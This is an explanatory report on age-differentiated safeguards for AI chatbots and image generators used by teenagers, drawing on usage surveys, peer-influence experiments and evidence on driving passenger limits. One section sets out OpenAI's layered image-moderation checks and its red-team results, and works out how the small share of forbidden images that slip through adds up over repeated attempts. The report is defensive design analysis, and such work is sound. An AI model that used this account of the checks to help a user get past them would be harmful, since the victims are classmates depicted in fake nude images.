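# Designing safeguards on AI image and text generators for teenagers, using research on peer influence and risk taking

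## How teenagers use AI generators and where a safeguard can act

An AI generator is a program that produces text or images on request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer in writing, and many also make pictures; other tools only create or edit images. A safeguard is any feature that a generator's maker adds to prevent harm, such as a refusal, a warning or a limit on hours of use. Some makers now give users they believe are under 18 a stricter version of the product than adults get.

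Designing these age-differentiated safeguards is partly a psychological problem. Teenagers (ages 13 to 17) often use generators with or for their friends, and some misuse them with or for friends too, most visibly to make fake nudes of classmates. Psychologists have long studied how friends, impulses and rewards affect the risks that adolescents take. It is less obvious how to apply that research to software, which could block a request, slow it down, involve a parent, or first try to find out the user's age.

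### How many teenagers use them

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Of the teenagers, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. The most common purposes were looking up information (57%) and schoolwork (54%), but 47% had used a chatbot for fun, and about four in ten had used one to make or edit images or videos.

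Later surveys give higher figures. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among those aged 13 to 15, 71% had used a chatbot and 45% an image or video generator; among those aged 16 and 17, the shares were 77% and 46%. The newest numbers, from October 2026, are in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people. In that survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) also covers a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, in which 90% of 5,500 school students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. The surveys differ in age range, wording and sampling,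 so the gap between 64% and 90% does not measure growth.

Common Sense Media found that, among teenagers who use AI, 83% of those aged 13 to 15 and 94% of those aged 16 and 17 use it on their own device. A filter on the school network or the family computer would miss much of that use.

Surveys provide little information about the social side of teenagers' AI use. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, sorted 11,083 posts about AI from r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, by theme. The largest theme, at 37%, was everyday and social use, which included asking for advice, editing something to show to friends, and passing on a funny result. One poster had followed a chatbot's advice on a date and came back to warn others. Posts about personal control and safety, where words such as "deepfake", "face" and "nudes" stood out, became a larger part of the discussion between 2023 and 2026. People who post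 on one forum are not a representative sample of teenagers, but the posts show that AI comes up in ordinary talk among friends.

### One request, from account to group chat

Suppose a 15-year-old uploads a photo of a friend and asks ChatGPT to put the friend on the cover of a football magazine. The request passes through several stages before anyone sees a picture, and a safeguard can act at each one.

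The first place a safeguard can act is the account. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI moves users into a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI has written that it defaults to the under-18 version when the estimate is uncertain. Limits on hours, features and what a parent can see are all tied to the account. However, some services can be used without one. Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, in which case there is no stated age and little history from which to estimate one.

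The user then writes a prompt and may add a photo. The app can still show a message before it generates anything. OpenAI, for example, cautions teenagers at this point against sharing private or sensitive images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes two checks that run after the user sends a request. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies, and a request that breaks them goes no further. A second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines the text and the uploaded picture together, because an innocent school photo and a short instruction can each look harmless alone but combine into a malicious edit.

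The next place a safeguard can act is the model itself. OpenAI filters the training data for its image models, partly to keep out sexual material involving minors. A text model can decline a request, or answer a teenager more cautiously than an adult. OpenAI has safeguards that guide ChatGPT to take extra care with under-18s on subjects such as dangerous activities. Smaller developers can add their own check around a text model, and OpenAI has published teen safety policies, written as prompts, for this purpose. One of them covers "dangerous activities and challenges".

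The monitor also inspects the finished picture before it reaches the screen. This last check catches harmless-looking requests that produced harmful pictures. OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden images. For sexual content, one of the two Images 2.5 models produced a safe picture 10.4% of the time, the checks blocked 89.1% of attempts, and 0.52% ended with a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The test covered sexual content in general, so it doesn't give separate results for pictures of real people, including classmates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

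A 0.52% success rate is nearly negligible for a single attempt, but a user can try again. If each attempt had that chance independently, at least one would succeed about 5% of the time in ten attempts and about 41% of the time in a hundred. This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI's test did not measure repeated independent attempts. It shows why a maker might also review accounts afterwards for patterns across requests, in addition to judging each request on its own.

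Once the user has the picture and can send it on, the generator's maker has little control over it. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to the file, using the C2PA industry standard, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These can help someone establish later that AI made the image, but they don't prevent a teenager from sending it to a group chat. Any further obstacle at this stage has to come from the messaging or social app.

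These checks depend on a generator's maker choosing to build them. Nudify apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, are designed to produce what the checks would block. Users blocked by one service may move to another with fewer safeguards. This effect, known as displacement, limits what any single company can achieve.

### Four designs and a plain refusal

Friction is a small obstacle before an action, such as a question or a warning, that the user can get past. OpenAI's upload reminder is one example. Another, described in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, is its suggestion that teenagers take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

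A delay is an enforced wait before a user can complete an action or use the service again. Unlike a warning, it cannot be dismissed with a click. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours, when the service is unavailable, are a scheduled delay. A generator could also hold back a finished picture for some minutes.

Supervision means that a parent or other responsible person sets limits or learns of certain events. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can set Quiet Hours and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. They can also switch off image generation, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens*. These controls require a parent to take part. In the Pew survey, 51% of parents believed that their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. McClain and colleagues found that 42% of parents had never talked with their teenager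 about chatbots.

An age check is any method of finding out whether a user is under 18. The service may ask for a birth date, request an identity document (age verification), estimate age from a face, or infer it from how someone uses the account (age prediction). An age check only determines which users get the other safeguards, and users can easily lie when asked their age. The popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute put use among nine-year-olds at 36%.

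Products combine these designs. Quiet Hours, for example, are a delay, and they are also supervision when a parent sets them. They apply to the right people only if the age check has worked.

A plain refusal is a different kind of safeguard because it can apply to everyone. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, whoever asks for them. A company does not need to know the user's age to refuse such requests. Age still matters for how the refusal is worded, what happens after it, and how to handle requests that the company would grant to an adult.

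### Two sample requests

Two invented requests make the designs easier to compare. In the photo request, a 15-year-old is in a group chat with friends, and someone has posted a picture of a classmate. The 15-year-old uploads it to an image generator and asks for a version without clothes while the friends wait for the result. The classmate, who could be harmed, is not in the chat and may not know about it.

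In the dare request, another 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to carry out a dangerous dare, and is the person most likely to be hurt. The chatbot can tell little about the purpose from the wording alone, because a worried friend, a teacher or a teenager who wants a reason to back out could ask the same question. Refusing everyone would therefore turn away people with good reasons to ask, which is not a serious problem with the photo request.

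### Three claims about adolescents

The case for treating teenagers differently rests on three claims from developmental psychology, which *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) restates for chatbot designers.

One claim is that adolescents take more risks in a peer setting than alone. A peer setting is one where people of about the same age watch, take part or will soon see the result, so a group chat counts even if nobody else is in the room. Psychologists have tested the claim mostly in laboratory games, with other young people present or said to be watching.

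Another explanation for teenage risk taking is that the brain systems that support impulse control, planning and the weighing of risks mature late. On this account, a teenager may know that something is a bad idea but act on impulse before that knowledge has any effect. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that adolescents reason well in neutral conditions and are more vulnerable when emotion or an immediate reward is involved.

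The remaining claim is that adolescents are more sensitive to rewards, including the approval of friends, so the prospect of a reward drives their choices more strongly. The systems behind this sensitivity mature earlier than those behind impulse control, which leaves the two out of balance for some years. With generators, the reward that matters is more likely to be a laugh from the group chat than enjoyment of the tool, since only 11% of the teenage users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's figures enjoyed AI "a lot".

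Different explanations of teenage risk taking favour different safeguards. If the cause is impulse, a short wait might be enough, since the urge may pass. If it is the audience, a one-minute wait changes little while the friends are still there, and a longer wait or a private moment might do more. If it is the reward, it may help to change what the teenager believes friends do or approve of, which psychologists call a peer norm. A teenager who planned the act the day before will get past a warning, however good their impulse control is.

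The claim about peers is also ambiguous. It may mean that friends make teenagers take more risks, or that friends have a larger effect on teenagers than on adults. The first is enough reason to design safeguards with groups in mind, but only the second is a reason to do so for under-18s in particular.

### How to read an effect size

Experiments on these claims use different tasks and scoring systems, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. The measure that appears most often is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

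*g* ≈ (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Suppose teenagers average 12 risky choices in a game when friends watch and 10 when they play alone, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. Dividing the difference of 2 by 5 gives 0.4. Hedges' g shrinks this slightly to correct for upward bias in small samples, so with 20 teenagers in each group it is about 0.39. A positive number here means more risk with friends present, but the sign depends on which group a study subtracts from the other.

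Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The labels are conventions, and it is easier to see what the numbers mean by asking how far the two groups overlap. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the figures are these:

| *g* | Share of group A above group B's average | Chance that a random member of A outscores a random member of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
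| 0.2 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 71% |

Even a medium effect leaves a great deal of overlap between the groups, so it is a poor guide to what one particular teenager will do. A small effect can still matter to a company with millions of teenage users if teenagers behave on their phones much as they do in the laboratory, which *g* does not measure.

The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is also worth checking. In the example, with 20 teenagers in each group, it would run from roughly −0.2 to 1.0, so the experiment could not distinguish a large effect from no effect or a small one in the opposite direction. With 200 in each group and the same averages, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.6.

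## Experiments on teenagers taking risks in front of peers

Researchers cannot ask teenagers to take dangerous risks, so most of the evidence on how friends affect risk taking comes from games in which players can win points or money by taking chances. The researchers compare people who play alone with people who play in the company of peers. In different experiments, the peers may sit in the room, watch from the next room, give advice or approve of risk, and the results depend heavily on which of these they do.

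### A driving game, alone and with two others

Gardner and Steinberg (2005) ran the first experiment to compare age groups in this way, reported in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*. They recruited 306 people in three age groups (13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or over) and randomly assigned them to take part alone or with two others of their own age. Everyone completed two questionnaires about risk and played Chicken, a computer game in which the player drives a car as far as possible along a track, knowing that a wall may appear at any moment. A crash wipes out the points from that round.

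*Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making* (Albert, Chein and Steinberg, 2013), a review of work from the researchers' own laboratory, describes an experiment in which three age groups played a driving game. The groups took about equal risks when playing alone. With two peers in the room, the youngest players scored twice as high on an index of risky driving as players of the same age who were alone. The 18-to-22 group scored about 50% higher with peers present, and the adults drove the same either way. Questionnaires gave similar results, with people in groups paying more attention to the benefits of risky behaviour than to its costs.

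Taken at face value, the experiment shows that company made teenagers take more risks and affected them more than adults. But the players could talk freely to each other. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, point out that different players may have received very different advice, and that people who came with friends already knew what those friends thought of risk. The doubling therefore combines the effect of having an audience with the effect of what the audience said.

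Elfield (2014) used Chicken for a master's thesis, with peers present for everyone, and found no significant difference between adolescents and adults. The scores closely matched those of the White participants in the original experiment. Elfield took this as a reason to question whether Chicken is a valid measure of risk taking. Nobody in that comparison played alone, so it can't measure how much the audience changed behaviour.

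### Friends watching a brain scan

Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers increase adolescent risk taking*, studied what happens in the brain when friends watch. Teenagers aged 14 to 18, young adults aged 19 to 22, and older adults played a driving game called Stoplight in a brain scanner. Players try to finish a straight road quickly to earn money, and at each of 20 junctions the light turns yellow as the car approaches. They can brake and wait briefly, or drive on and risk a crash that would delay them longer.

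Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019) used the same settings in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making*. Waiting takes three seconds, a crash carries a six-second penalty, and a player who drives on has an even chance of crashing. Both choices therefore lose about the same amount of time on average, so repeatedly driving on reflects a taste for risk rather than a better strategy.

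Each participant played in the scanner once alone and once knowing that two friends of the same age and sex were watching on a monitor in a nearby room. The teenagers took significantly more risks when their friends were watching, but the adults did not. When watched, the teenagers also had more activity in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two brain regions involved in valuing rewards. Greater activity in these regions was followed by more risk taking. Regions involved in self-control were less active in teenagers than in adults, but being watched did not change activity in those regions.

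Chein and colleagues concluded that friends make the rewards of a risky choice more attractive but do not weaken self-control. Albert and colleagues describe an experiment on 18- and 19-year-olds that fits this account. Those who took part with two peers ran more yellow lights than those who were alone, and more strongly preferred money now over more money later. They did just as well on Go/No-Go, which tests the ability to hold back a keypress.

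The scans are only indirect evidence of how a teenager felt about the friends next door, because the ventral striatum is active in many situations. The researchers also did not alter this activity, so they could not show that it caused the risk taking. Performance in Stoplight depends more on seeking excitement than on impulse control, so friends might weaken impulse control in situations that the game does not capture.

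*Group Influences on Young Adult Warfighters' Risk-Taking* (Steinberg, 2016), a final report to the US Army, describes an experiment in which 101 men aged 18 to 22 had to find out which decks of cards made money and which lost it. Those who played in front of peers learned faster from both wins and losses than those who played alone. The faster learning from losses is another result that would be hard to explain if friends only made rewards more attractive. Friends may instead make everything that happens in front of them matter more, including losses.

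### The pooled results

Individual experiments have had conflicting results on whether teenagers take more risks in front of peers, and the average effect differs between two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) covers 53 research reports with 186 effect sizes and more than 5,000 participants. Adolescents took more risks when peers observed them, but the average effect was small (*g* = 0.16). At that size, about 56% of observed adolescents would take more risks than the average unobserved adolescent.

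The results varied widely around the average. Around 83% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments, and the rest was chance. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.28. If those effects follow a bell curve, an audience would reduce risk taking in more than a quarter of the situations researchers have set up. The most important difference between the experiments was the peers' attitude. The effect was statistically significant only when the peers also expressed a preference for risk.

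*A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025), from the University of Delaware, covers 79 reports and more than 9,500 participants and finds an average effect of 0.47. This does not correct the 0.16 from the 2022 meta-analysis, because most of the difference probably comes from the two studies asking different questions. The 2025 meta-analysis includes helpful and antisocial behaviour as well as risk taking, and experiments in which teenagers saw what their peers did or received feedback from them. The 2022 meta-analysis covers only risky decisions under direct observation.

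The 2025 meta-analysis also found that peer norms, which in these experiments meant seeing peers behave in a certain way, had a stronger effect than the presence of peers or their feedback. The two meta-analyses agree that teenagers respond more to evidence of what their peers do or like than to their presence.

Defoe and colleagues found no overall effect of peers on risk taking when they tested 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 with the driving game Stoplight. Some pupils played without contact with others, and some played in groups of three classmates of the same sex, who took turns and could talk. Those in groups drove through 33.9% of the lights, and those without contact drove through 33.5%. Boys tended to take more risks in groups and girls fewer. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. The researchers suggest that the boys'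 groups may have encouraged risk and the girls' groups discouraged it, though they did not record what the groups said. Only 79 of the 120 pupils in the group condition finished the game, mostly because time ran out.

Lorenz and Kray (2022), in *Explore with Me*, used a different game with 184 people aged 8 to 18. Players earn five cents for each pump of a virtual balloon but lose that balloon's money if it bursts before they save it. Everyone played once alone and once believing that a peer of about the same age was watching by webcam. The peer did not exist. The supposed audience did not change the average number of pumps. In a statistical model that separates a general willingness to pump from learning and from trying things out, that willingness was slightly lower when players thought they were being watched. Younger girls experimented more when they thought someone was watching.

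The exception was participants who described themselves as easily influenced by friends, who pumped more when they believed a peer was watching. Taking more risk in the balloon game is a poor measure of bad judgement. Players averaged 26.5 pumps, but 64 would have earned the most, so most of them would have done better by taking more risk.

### Strangers online, advice and likes

A peer watching by webcam is closer to a teenager's experience of AI tools than a friend in the next chair. Albert and colleagues describe another experiment with an unseen audience, in which late adolescents believed that a stranger their own age was watching from an adjoining room. They became keener on immediate rewards, but only those who had rated themselves as less able to resist their peers gambled more.

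Haddad and colleagues tested the effect of being watched by peers separately from the effect of peers' advice. They told 40 adolescents aged 11 to 18 and 24 adults aged 20 to 38 that three strangers of their own age and sex were online with them and would judge "what sort of person you are" from their choices. The researchers had invented the strangers. In the riskiest gambles, players chose between a 10% chance of 900 points and a 90% chance of 100 points, which are worth the same on average. The table gives the share of these gambles in which each group chose the 10% chance.

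| Condition | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 40% | 26% |
| Strangers watch | 46% | 16% |
| Strangers advise the risky choice | 73% | 91% |
| Strangers advise the safe choice | 31% | 9% |

The adolescents took far more risks than the adults when strangers were watching. This difference arose mainly because the adults became more careful, while the small rise among adolescents was not significant. If the experiment had tested both groups only under observation, the audience would have seemed to make teenagers reckless.

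Advice from strangers had a much larger effect than being watched by them, and adults followed risky advice even more often than adolescents did. Safe advice had a strong effect on adults but only a weak one on adolescents. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the adolescents may have suspected the strangers of trying to limit their winnings. They also warn that they could not check whether most of the adolescents believed the strangers were real, and that friends might have had a stronger influence.

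In *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, adolescents completed a simulated driving task with real peers as passengers. They crashed much more often when the passengers had a strong preference for risk and actively gave guidance.

*The Developing Brain in the Digital Era* describes an experiment in which Sherman and colleagues showed an imitation of Instagram to 34 adolescents aged 13 to 18 in a scanner. The adolescents looked at 148 photos: 40 from their own accounts, 66 of neutral subjects such as food or friends, and 42 of risky behaviour such as smoking or drinking. Each photo had either a popular number of likes (23 to 45) or an unpopular one (0 to 22). The researchers invented these numbers but told the adolescents that the likes came from earlier participants.

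*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes an experiment in which teenagers' nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when their own photos had many likes. University students with an average age of almost 20 had the same reaction, so it is not limited to minors. When the teenagers looked at photos of risky behaviour, several regions involved in self-control were less active. The experiment measured responses to pictures, and participants had no chance to do anything risky in the scanner. It supports the idea that likes work as a social reward, but does not show whether they lead teenagers to copy what they see.

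### Age, impulse and reward

Experts most often explain these results with a theory that depends on two age curves. Albert and colleagues describe impulse control, planning and concern for the future as improving at a roughly steady rate throughout the teenage years. A 17-year-old is on average well ahead of a 13-year-old.

Reward sensitivity is harder to establish. *Neural representation of expected value in the adolescent brain* (2014) reports that adolescents value rewards more than adults do, with an exaggerated response in the ventral striatum, and that this makes them gamble more. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income and task performance. Albert and colleagues acknowledge, however, that experts disagree about whether adolescents are unusually sensitive to money and other non-social rewards. They see much less dispute that people are most sensitive to social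 signals, such as faces and acceptance by peers, during adolescence.

Susceptibility to peers may also change between 13 and 17. In a questionnaire study that Defoe and colleagues cite, resistance to peer influence was flat from age 10 to 14 and rose from 14 to 18. But Lorenz and Kray gave a German version of the questionnaire to people aged 8 to 18 and found no age trend, so the pattern is uncertain.

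Defoe's review *Heightened adolescent risk-taking* starts from the first meta-analysis of age differences in laboratory risk taking, which found that adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. When the task allowed players to opt out of the gamble, adolescents took fewer risks than children. Outside the laboratory, however, adolescents are the ones who more often drink, drive dangerously and break the law. The review attributes this to exposure, since children have less access to alcohol, cars and unsupervised evenings.

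Teenagers' decisions also depend on their emotional state. Psychologists call calm decisions "cold" and those that involve emotion or an immediate reward "hot". Albert and colleagues report that in calm laboratory tests adolescents weigh risks as competently as adults. They also describe an experiment in which children, adolescents and adults had to press a key for some faces but not for others. Adolescents wrongly pressed the key more often for happy faces than for calm ones.

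However, the effect of being watched by a peer can depend on the teenager's age and the type of task. Defoe and colleagues cite an experiment in which a watching peer increased younger adolescents' risk taking mainly in the cold (calm) version of a task, and older adolescents' mainly in the hot (exciting) version. A safeguard designed on the assumption that teenagers are sensible only when calm will be roughly right on average but wrong about many of them.

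### The dual-systems theory and its critics

According to the dual-systems theory, reward sensitivity matures before impulse control. *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers* places the reward system in regions such as the ventral striatum and the control system in the prefrontal cortex.

Albert and colleagues explain the effect of peers on teenage risk taking in three steps. First, a person's mood affects choices unrelated to what caused it. In one experiment, people who had seen happy faces too briefly to notice them poured and drank more of an unfamiliar drink than people who had seen angry faces. Second, adolescents react more strongly than adults to social signals, and friends are the strongest of these signals. Third, adolescents are less able to control their impulses. Being with friends therefore puts teenagers in a mood that makes immediate rewards more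 appealing, including rewards unrelated to their friends.

If this theory is right, the presence of friends is enough to set off the process, and what they think should hardly matter. The theory is weakest on this point, because the 2022 meta-analysis found only an extremely small effect when peers did not favour risk. A 2024 commentary, *Meta-analysis: a tool for constructing theories or evaluating interventions*, argues that older research on small groups had already explained this pattern by normative pressure, meaning that people move towards what the group values. On that view, a teenager takes a risk because the group would like it, and the explanation does not require a special state of the adolescent brain.

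Other critics object to the age curve. If an imbalance between the two systems caused risk taking, adolescents should take more risks than children in the laboratory, where everyone has the same opportunities, but on average they do not. Lorenz and Kray argue instead that a choice that looks reckless may be exploration. A player who does not know when a balloon will burst has to test it, and can use that information later.

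The theory's supporters have answered some of these criticisms. Albert and colleagues expect little difference between ages in calm tests because they think the imbalance appears only when emotions or friends are involved. They also accept that the separation between the two systems is partly artificial, since each affects the other. Evidence from Steinberg's own laboratory partly supports the critics' view of exploration. The men who played the card game in front of peers also explored more than those who played alone. Steinberg attributes the exploring to a stronger interest in immediate rewards, and thinks that it may speed up learning as well as increase risk taking.

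The right safeguard depends on which of these accounts is correct. Waiting until the friends have gone is enough only if their presence alone alters a teenager's judgement. If their approval matters, a teenager alone with a lively group chat is no safer than one in a crowded room. If the cause is exposure, as Defoe's review suggests, the priority is to keep the dangerous option out of reach, whatever state the teenager is in. The experiments support approval more than mere presence, and they do not contradict the exposure account.

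### Older companions, parents and better norms

Some of the most encouraging experiments include an older person in the audience. Steinberg tested men aged 18 to 22, and in the first experiment 125 played alone and 100 played in front of three men their own age. Those with an audience took more risks in Stoplight and preferred immediate rewards more strongly. In the second experiment, another 100 men played in front of two peers and a man aged 25 to 30, and their choices resembled those of the men who had played alone.

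In a third experiment, men who played alone took 0.40 standard deviations more risk after a demanding 20-minute exercise in self-control. This mental fatigue did not increase risk taking among men who played in front of peers. Steinberg suspects that circumstances can increase the pull of rewards only up to a limit. If so, a tired teenager alone with a phone late at night may feel about the same pull as a rested one among friends, although all the participants were adult men and none was using a phone.

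*The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, a review of studies on adolescents, notes that the peer effect also disappeared when the participant's mother or an unfamiliar adult was present. In all of these cases, the older person was there while the participant made the decision. These experiments did not test the influence of a parent who receives an alert the next morning.

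Peers can also make each other more cautious. *Peer feedback decreases impulsive choice in adolescents with and without attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes an experiment in which adolescents chose between small rewards soon and larger ones later. They made fewer impulsive choices when they got feedback from peers who preferred to wait, but feedback from impulsive peers did not make them more impulsive. The paper attributes this difference to the participants' own preferences, which were already close to those of the patient peers and far from those of the impulsive ones. People may adopt a norm most easily when it is close to what they already think.

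This seems to conflict with the finding that adolescents gave little weight to safe advice from strangers, but the tasks differed, and learning how a group of peers chooses is not the same as being told what to do. Teenagers also differ in how they respond to norms. Telzer, Jorgensen and colleagues scanned 136 adolescents with an average age of almost 13 and asked what their friends did and approved of. Those who believed that their friends behaved badly also took more risks, but only if their ventral striatum responded strongly to social rewards and punishments. The study did not assign norms to the teenagers, so another possible explanation is that the more adventurous ones had chosen more adventurous friends.

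### What a designer may infer

The most useful inference is that a visible, approving audience matters more than the mere presence of friends. A 15-year-old making birthday cards with a chatbot is not in a risky situation just because friends are in the room. But in the photo request, the friends are waiting to see a particular image and have probably made it clear that they will enjoy it.

A generator usually has no access to a teenager's group chats, but its developers control its features, and some of those could influence teenagers as an audience would. A public count of likes under generated images, a list of the most popular edits or an invitation to join a trending challenge would each show a teenager what others approve of. The evidence on norms and likes is a reason to be careful with such features for users under 18, and to keep prohibited or dangerous material out of them altogether.

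The experiments give less support to the idea that teenagers are uniquely open to pressure. In the gambling experiment, adults followed risky advice from strangers in 91% of cases, so safeguards against pressure could protect adults too. The case for stricter treatment of teenagers rests more on their developing impulse control, sensitivity to acceptance and greater resistance to safe advice.

A company also cannot use these averages to identify which teenagers are at risk. In some experiments, self-rated resistance to peer influence predicted who would respond to an audience, but Steinberg looked for personality traits that predicted this and found none.

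It is also uncertain how well the games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Defoe and colleagues compared pupils' results in Stoplight with the pupils' own accounts of dangerous cycling, drinking, smoking, cannabis use and delinquency. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, so results in the game accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in what pupils reported.

The dare request is fairly close to what these experiments measured, because the person who takes the risk is also the one who could lose something. In the photo request, the classmate is harmed instead. Players of Chicken, Stoplight or the balloon game could lose only points, time or money, and none of the games let them amuse friends by hurting someone else.

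## Limits on passengers for new teenage drivers

The laboratory driving games carried no risk of injury, but on real roads teenagers and their friends die together in crashes. Lawmakers in New Zealand, most US states and elsewhere have responded by limiting how many young passengers a new driver may carry. Because the police record crashes, researchers could measure whether the limits worked.

### Three stages to a full licence

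Graduated licensing lets new drivers onto the road in stages. *Teenagers*, Weast's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes three. Learners drive only under supervision. After passing a road test, they receive an intermediate licence and may drive alone, but with limits on night driving and teenage passengers. The last stage is a full licence. New Zealand introduced the system in 1987, Florida brought it to the United States in 1996, and every state now has some version.

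California's 1998 law was the first in the United States with a serious passenger limit. *Evaluation and Compliance of Passenger Restrictions in a Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Chaudhary, Williams and Nissen, 2007), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes its rules. Teenagers could get a learner's permit at fifteen and a half and drive alone from 16, after holding the permit for six months and completing 50 hours of supervised driving. For the first six months of driving alone, or until they turned 17, they could carry passengers under 20 only if someone 25 or older was also in the car. Drivers younger than sixteen and a half also could not drive between midnight and 5 a.m.

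Other states chose different limits. When Chaudhary and colleagues wrote, 15 states allowed no young passengers at first, 16 allowed one, and four allowed two or three. Many exempted family members for convenience. Weast now describes best practice as a ban on all teenage passengers, a night driving limit starting at 8 p.m., and no solo driving before 17.

Northern Ireland launched the UK's first graduated licence scheme on 1 October 2026 (Jervis, *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*). Its passenger limit applies only to drivers under 24 and only from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. (Get Driving Test Ready, *Carrying Passengers After Passing Your Driving Test*, 2026).

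### How passengers change the risk

*Teen Driver Risk in Relation to Age and Number of Passengers* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2012) compares the deaths of 2,191 US drivers aged 16 and 17 with the miles that age group drove, as estimated from a national travel survey. The table shows these drivers' risk of dying per mile, relative to driving alone.

| Passengers | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
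|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| One under 21 | 1.44 | 1.01 to 2.04 |
| Two under 21 | 2.02 | 1.36 to 2.99 |
| Three or more under 21 | 4.39 | 1.45 to 13.31 |
| At least one aged 35 or older | 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.60 |

The figure for three or more passengers is very uncertain. For crashes of any severity, the increases with young passengers were smaller and not statistically significant. The travel survey recorded ages only for passengers who lived with the driver. Tefft and colleagues counted all other passengers as under 21, which probably makes young passengers look less dangerous than they are. On the other hand, trips with three friends may differ from solo trips in ways such as the time of day. Among teenagers driving alone, the death rate per mile was more than six times as high between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as during the rest of the day.

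The risk also depends on who the passengers are. Chaudhary and colleagues cite research in which male passengers raised the risk most, while a teenage boy driving a teenage girl was less likely to crash than one driving alone. Observers outside high schools saw teenagers follow the car ahead more closely with a boy in the car and leave more room with a girl. *Learning to Drive Safely* attributes the protective effect of adult passengers partly to their help in spotting hazards and partly to the cautious driving they expect. This fits the laboratory finding that teenagers respond more to what the audience approves of than to its presence.

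Passengers also distract drivers. *Young Driver Crash Rates and Iowa's Passenger Restriction Waiver* (Reyes, Kim and Carney, 2018) cites research in which in-car cameras recorded nearly 1,700 crashes of teenage drivers. In almost 15% of them, the driver was attending to a passenger in the six seconds before the crash. A passenger limit therefore removes a distraction as well as an audience, and the evaluations cannot separate the two effects.

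### Whether the limits worked

Chaudhary and colleagues compared three states that had introduced or tightened a passenger limit with similar states that had not, pairing California with Arizona, Massachusetts with Connecticut, and Virginia with Maryland. They looked for a change in monthly crash rates when each law took effect.

About 740 fewer 16-year-old drivers a year were in crashes in California, 173 fewer in Massachusetts and 454 fewer in Virginia. Injuries to 15- to 17-year-olds, whether they were driving, riding or walking, also fell in all three states. Relative to population, the number of 16-year-old drivers in crashes fell most in Virginia, which had cut its limit from three passengers to one and kept the new limit in place for a year. But California introduced its passenger limit together with its other graduated licensing rules, so those rules may account for some of the improvement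 there.

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the passenger limit by combining data from many states. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015) pooled 14 studies and found that a limit of one teenage passenger for at least six months was associated with a 20% fall in fatal crashes in which a 16-year-old was driving with a passenger. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports a 9% fall in fatal crashes with teenage passengers for drivers aged 16 and 17. IIHS's *Study of teen fatal crash rates adds to evidence of GDL benefits* reports a fatal crash rate 15% lower with a one-passenger limit than with no limit. Some difference between these results is expected because the studies count different crashes and cover different ages.

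The evidence for a strict passenger limit is good, but fewer and less consistent results support a total ban over a limit of one. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, a national study, linked limits of zero or one passenger to larger reductions in fatal crash rates than looser limits or none. Reyes and colleagues quote its estimates as a 21% lower fatal crash rate with no teenage passengers and 7% lower with one. But in NHTSA's analysis, the crash rate of 16-year-olds fell by 14% under programmes that banned teenage passengers and by 24% under programmes that allowed one. NHTSA warns against comparing these two figures directly because the programmes also differed in other rules.

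All of this evidence is observational. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, found no randomised trials of graduated licensing, since a state cannot easily assign licence rules at random. The NIH-funded researchers found that deaths fell among white, African-American and Asian teenage drivers, but not among Hispanic teenage drivers.

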